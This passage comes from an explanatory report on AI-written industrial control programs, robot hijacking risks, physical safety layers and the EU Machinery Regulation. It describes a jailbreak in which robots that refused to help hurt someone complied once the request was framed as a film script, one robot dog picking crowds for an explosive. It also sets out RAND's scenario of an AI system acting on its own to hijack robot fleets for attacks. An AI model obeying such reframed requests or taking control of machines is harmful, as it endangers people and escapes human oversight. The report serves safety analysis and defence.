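| Tu and colleagues, plant projects | 65 | 89.4% | Score of 52.2 out of 100 | No |
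| Chen and colleagues | 301 | 84% | 72% | No |
| Kim and colleagues, with GPT-5.5 | 100 | Not reported separately | 84% (easy), 25% (hard) | No, a simulation |
| Kersting and Benndorf | One sorting machine | Yes, in the example shown | Not measured | Yes |

The rates are not directly comparable because each group used its own tasks and definition of success. The rules can also be wrong. Engineers audited the 117 single-block tasks, which came from the Agents4PLC project, and found faults in the answer keys of 43.

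A PLC program can compile and finish in the right state but still produce wrong outputs before then. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a program had to shift a row of four values along by one place. It copied the new value into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the new value filled all four places at once. Two scans later, a reset cleared the row and hid the mistake. On a real machine, those outputs might have switched four valves. Among 157 programs with wrong behaviour, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

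Physical equipment adds another problem, because a command takes time to have an effect. Kim and colleagues describe a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program should instead wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

GPT-5.5 handled such problems well within a single job. Its success rate fell to 25% when independent jobs had to share equipment, and its programs broke at least one safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control runs. Some programs in the study broke a rule but still finished the job, so completing a job is poor evidence that a program is safe.

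The models in that test wrote each program in one attempt, without tools, so the results might understate what an agent could do. Kim and colleagues also tried four systems that check and repair their own code, but none improved the results consistently. In one case, the program and the rules for checking it contained the same mistake. Both required the gripper to hold a workpiece until the next station confirmed receiving it, which the station could do only after the gripper let go. The program therefore passed its own checks and then waited forever. The simulation may also be inaccurate, since nobody has compared its machines with measurements from real ones.

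Tu and colleagues had more success with repeated testing. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score on plant projects rose from 23.1 to 54.1 as they added a review of the requirements, a compiler and tests of the running program. In a refinery example, a valve controller had to use one setting when the flow was low and another when a sensor failed. The agent's first version compiled but used the sensor-failure setting in both cases. The agent found the error by running the program with a simulated low flow, and corrected it. After any edit, the system discards all earlier test results, so the agent cannot deliver a version that it has not tested.

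Midea, the Chinese company that owns the robot maker KUKA, has built this system into KUKA's engineering software. Midea reports that PLC development took 45% less time on average in its internal projects, but no outside group has measured this. Engineers still have to test each program on the actual plant before it goes into service.

The clearest example of an AI-written program on a physical plant is much smaller. Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, used a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. They gave the model a list of the machine's signals and its existing programs, but they also had to explain where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran. An engineer could ask questions, request code, have it compiled and install it on the PLC. The engineer had to start each step that affected the machine. The plant then carried out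 the new sequence. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured how often this works.

None of these projects describes an AI system that changed a production machine on its own initiative. They do suggest that an agent with an engineer's access could write a new PLC program, although it might coordinate a complicated plant badly. An agent would need much less skill to stop production.

### RAND's "software update" argument

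A changed PLC program affects one factory. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers the risk of someone changing many robots at once. It warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving a physical body to adversaries equipped with AI.

In this scenario, homes, streets and workplaces contain large numbers of capable robots. A hostile state, or an AI system acting on its own, exploits a flaw that many of them share and sends them malicious instructions. Because the robots have advanced AI on board, they can adapt to what they meet instead of following a fixed script. In one example, drones and driverless vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by carrying explosives to oil tanks, while other vehicles block the emergency services.

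This scenario requires robots that have several features at once. Millions of robots exist, but few combine the features that worry RAND most: high mobility, skilful hands and enough computing power for advanced AI. RAND's projected totals count mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones together, and RAND calls the market for humanoids "nascent". The shortage of robots with all these features matters less for crashes than for sabotage that involves handling equipment, because a hijacked car or heavy drone doesn't need hands to kill people.

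Many robots could plausibly share a weakness. Security researchers have found serious flaws in robots already on sale, and a maker often uses the same software in several models. Robots from different makers have less in common, so a single flaw would more likely expose one brand than every robot in a country.

Many robots also receive updates over a network. Digital signatures keep most outsiders from sending their own, but anyone who controlled the maker's signing key and build system could change the software on its whole fleet, which makes both extremely valuable to attackers. A government that could direct a manufacturer could do this without stealing the key. RAND has a related concern about China, where many of the leading humanoid makers are based.

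The attacker then needs an AI system that can control those bodies. RAND assumes this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and it acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. Current models often handle objects clumsily and get lost in corridors. But they can steer a robot using the walking policy it already has, so some attacks would need far less than AGI.

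Computing power is a more immediate obstacle. A large model needs more memory than most robots have. An attacker could run the model elsewhere and send commands over the network, as the laptop did in Project Fetch, but the robots would then need a constant connection, which defenders could cut. Steering a million robots at once would also require enormous data-centre capacity.

Finally, the robots' safety layers would have to fail. If malicious software took over the arm in the factory cell, the arm would still be behind its fence, and its main program could not overrule its safety controller. Delivery robots and drones have no fence, and even stopping can be dangerous for a drone, because it falls if it cuts its motors. RAND suggests that malfunctioning robots should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place to await repair.

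At the end of 2026, the assumptions about shared flaws and update routes are the most convincing, while those about general-purpose robots and on-board AGI remain speculative. A smaller attack, such as disabling one brand of car to block traffic, requires neither. RAND's conclusions are more moderate than its most quoted phrase suggests. It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and states that existing security practices could mitigate the risks "if properly applied".

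RAND also lists possible rules. Robots could be required to accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, which would make it harder to change a whole fleet over the air. AGI could be barred from building or downloading a robot's controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. Designers could leave out abilities a robot doesn't need, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do less harm than a hacked humanoid. Some of the proposals conflict. RAND suggests banning most wireless reception, but it also wants robots to receive keep-away signals, shutdown commands and instructions from authorised people, and makers would have to secure each of these connections.

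### Safety that does not depend on the model

Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot's safety should not depend on its AI model making the right decision. Fazl Barez, who studies AI safety at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues gave written instructions to a range of AI-controlled robots, without hacking their hardware. The systems refused direct commands to hurt someone, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to put an explosive device. The article shows that such tricks can work, but gives no success rates.

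Better refusals would not solve the whole problem. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a recipe for a bomb, but a robot's movement may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. In Barez's example, a robot pouring boiling water tilts the kettle the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He therefore wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails.

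The designers of a factory cell know where the arm can reach and where people are allowed to stand, so they can define safety as a few fixed limits on distance and speed. In a home or hospital, a robot often has to work close to people or touch them. A care robot that could never enter the space around a patient could not help her out of bed, and a force limit low enough to protect her throat might be too low for the robot to lift her. Neither a speed limit nor a force limit would stop a robot from pouring boiling water on someone, since it can do that slowly and gently.

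An exclusion zone also works only if the robot can detect the people the zone is meant to protect. That is hard when a patient lies under a blanket or a child stands behind a chair. Engineers often use a trained neural network to detect people, which means the safety layer depends on a model too. That model has a narrower job than the one that plans the robot's actions, so engineers can test it more thoroughly, but it can still miss someone.

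Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, suggests dividing authority between computers. A large model in a data centre may only propose an action. A computer near the robot checks the proposal and can change or reject it, and the robot's own controller keeps the final power to stop. Each proposal would include speed and force limits, any areas the robot must avoid, and an expiry time, such as half a second. If the network delayed a command past its expiry time, the robot would discard it rather than act on outdated information about the room. Ando, who works at Panasonic, presents this as a plan, not a tested product. He concedes that existing standards do not solve the problem of actions whose danger depends on their meaning, as with the kettle.

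### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 changed it. The Next Web also gave 20 January in its report on the launch of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS).

The regulation has special rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". These rules could cover a network that detects people and stops an arm, but would not cover one that only decides which casting to pick up, because it has no safety function. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for this work, must assess any covered system, and the maker's own declaration that it meets the rules is not enough. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether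 the rules cover a network that the maker trains once and then leaves unchanged.

The regulation also sets requirements for how such machines behave:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
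- The maker sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

Makers must protect safety-critical software against tampering, and machines must record evidence of any intervention in it, legitimate or not. These rules apply to machines that enter the market from January 2027, so they don't automatically cover robots already in use.

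An older robot can come under the regulation if somebody substantially modifies it, and a software change can be enough. Broadly, a substantial modification is one that the maker did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, so that the machine needs new protective devices, for example. Whoever makes the change takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. If a factory had an AI agent rewrite a robot's software in this way, those duties would most likely fall on the factory, since an AI system cannot hold them.

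The Next Web suggests that whoever writes an MHS file, which can limit a robot arm's speed and angles, may have written "a regulated safety component". This is possible, but the limits alone would not make the file one. Under the regulation, software counts as a safety component only if its supplier places it on the market separately and intends it to perform a safety function, and if its failure would endanger people. In the factory cell, the fence and safety controller protect workers even if the file contains the wrong speed, so the file is an operating limit that keeps the agent from damaging castings.

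The argument would be much stronger if a company sold the file and its driver as the means of keeping a robot arm from hitting people, and customers removed the fence as a result. Even then, the special rules for machine learning would probably not apply, because a fixed list of speeds and angles does not evolve. A factory that wrote such a file for its own robot would not be selling a separate component, but it would still have to show that the whole machine was safe.
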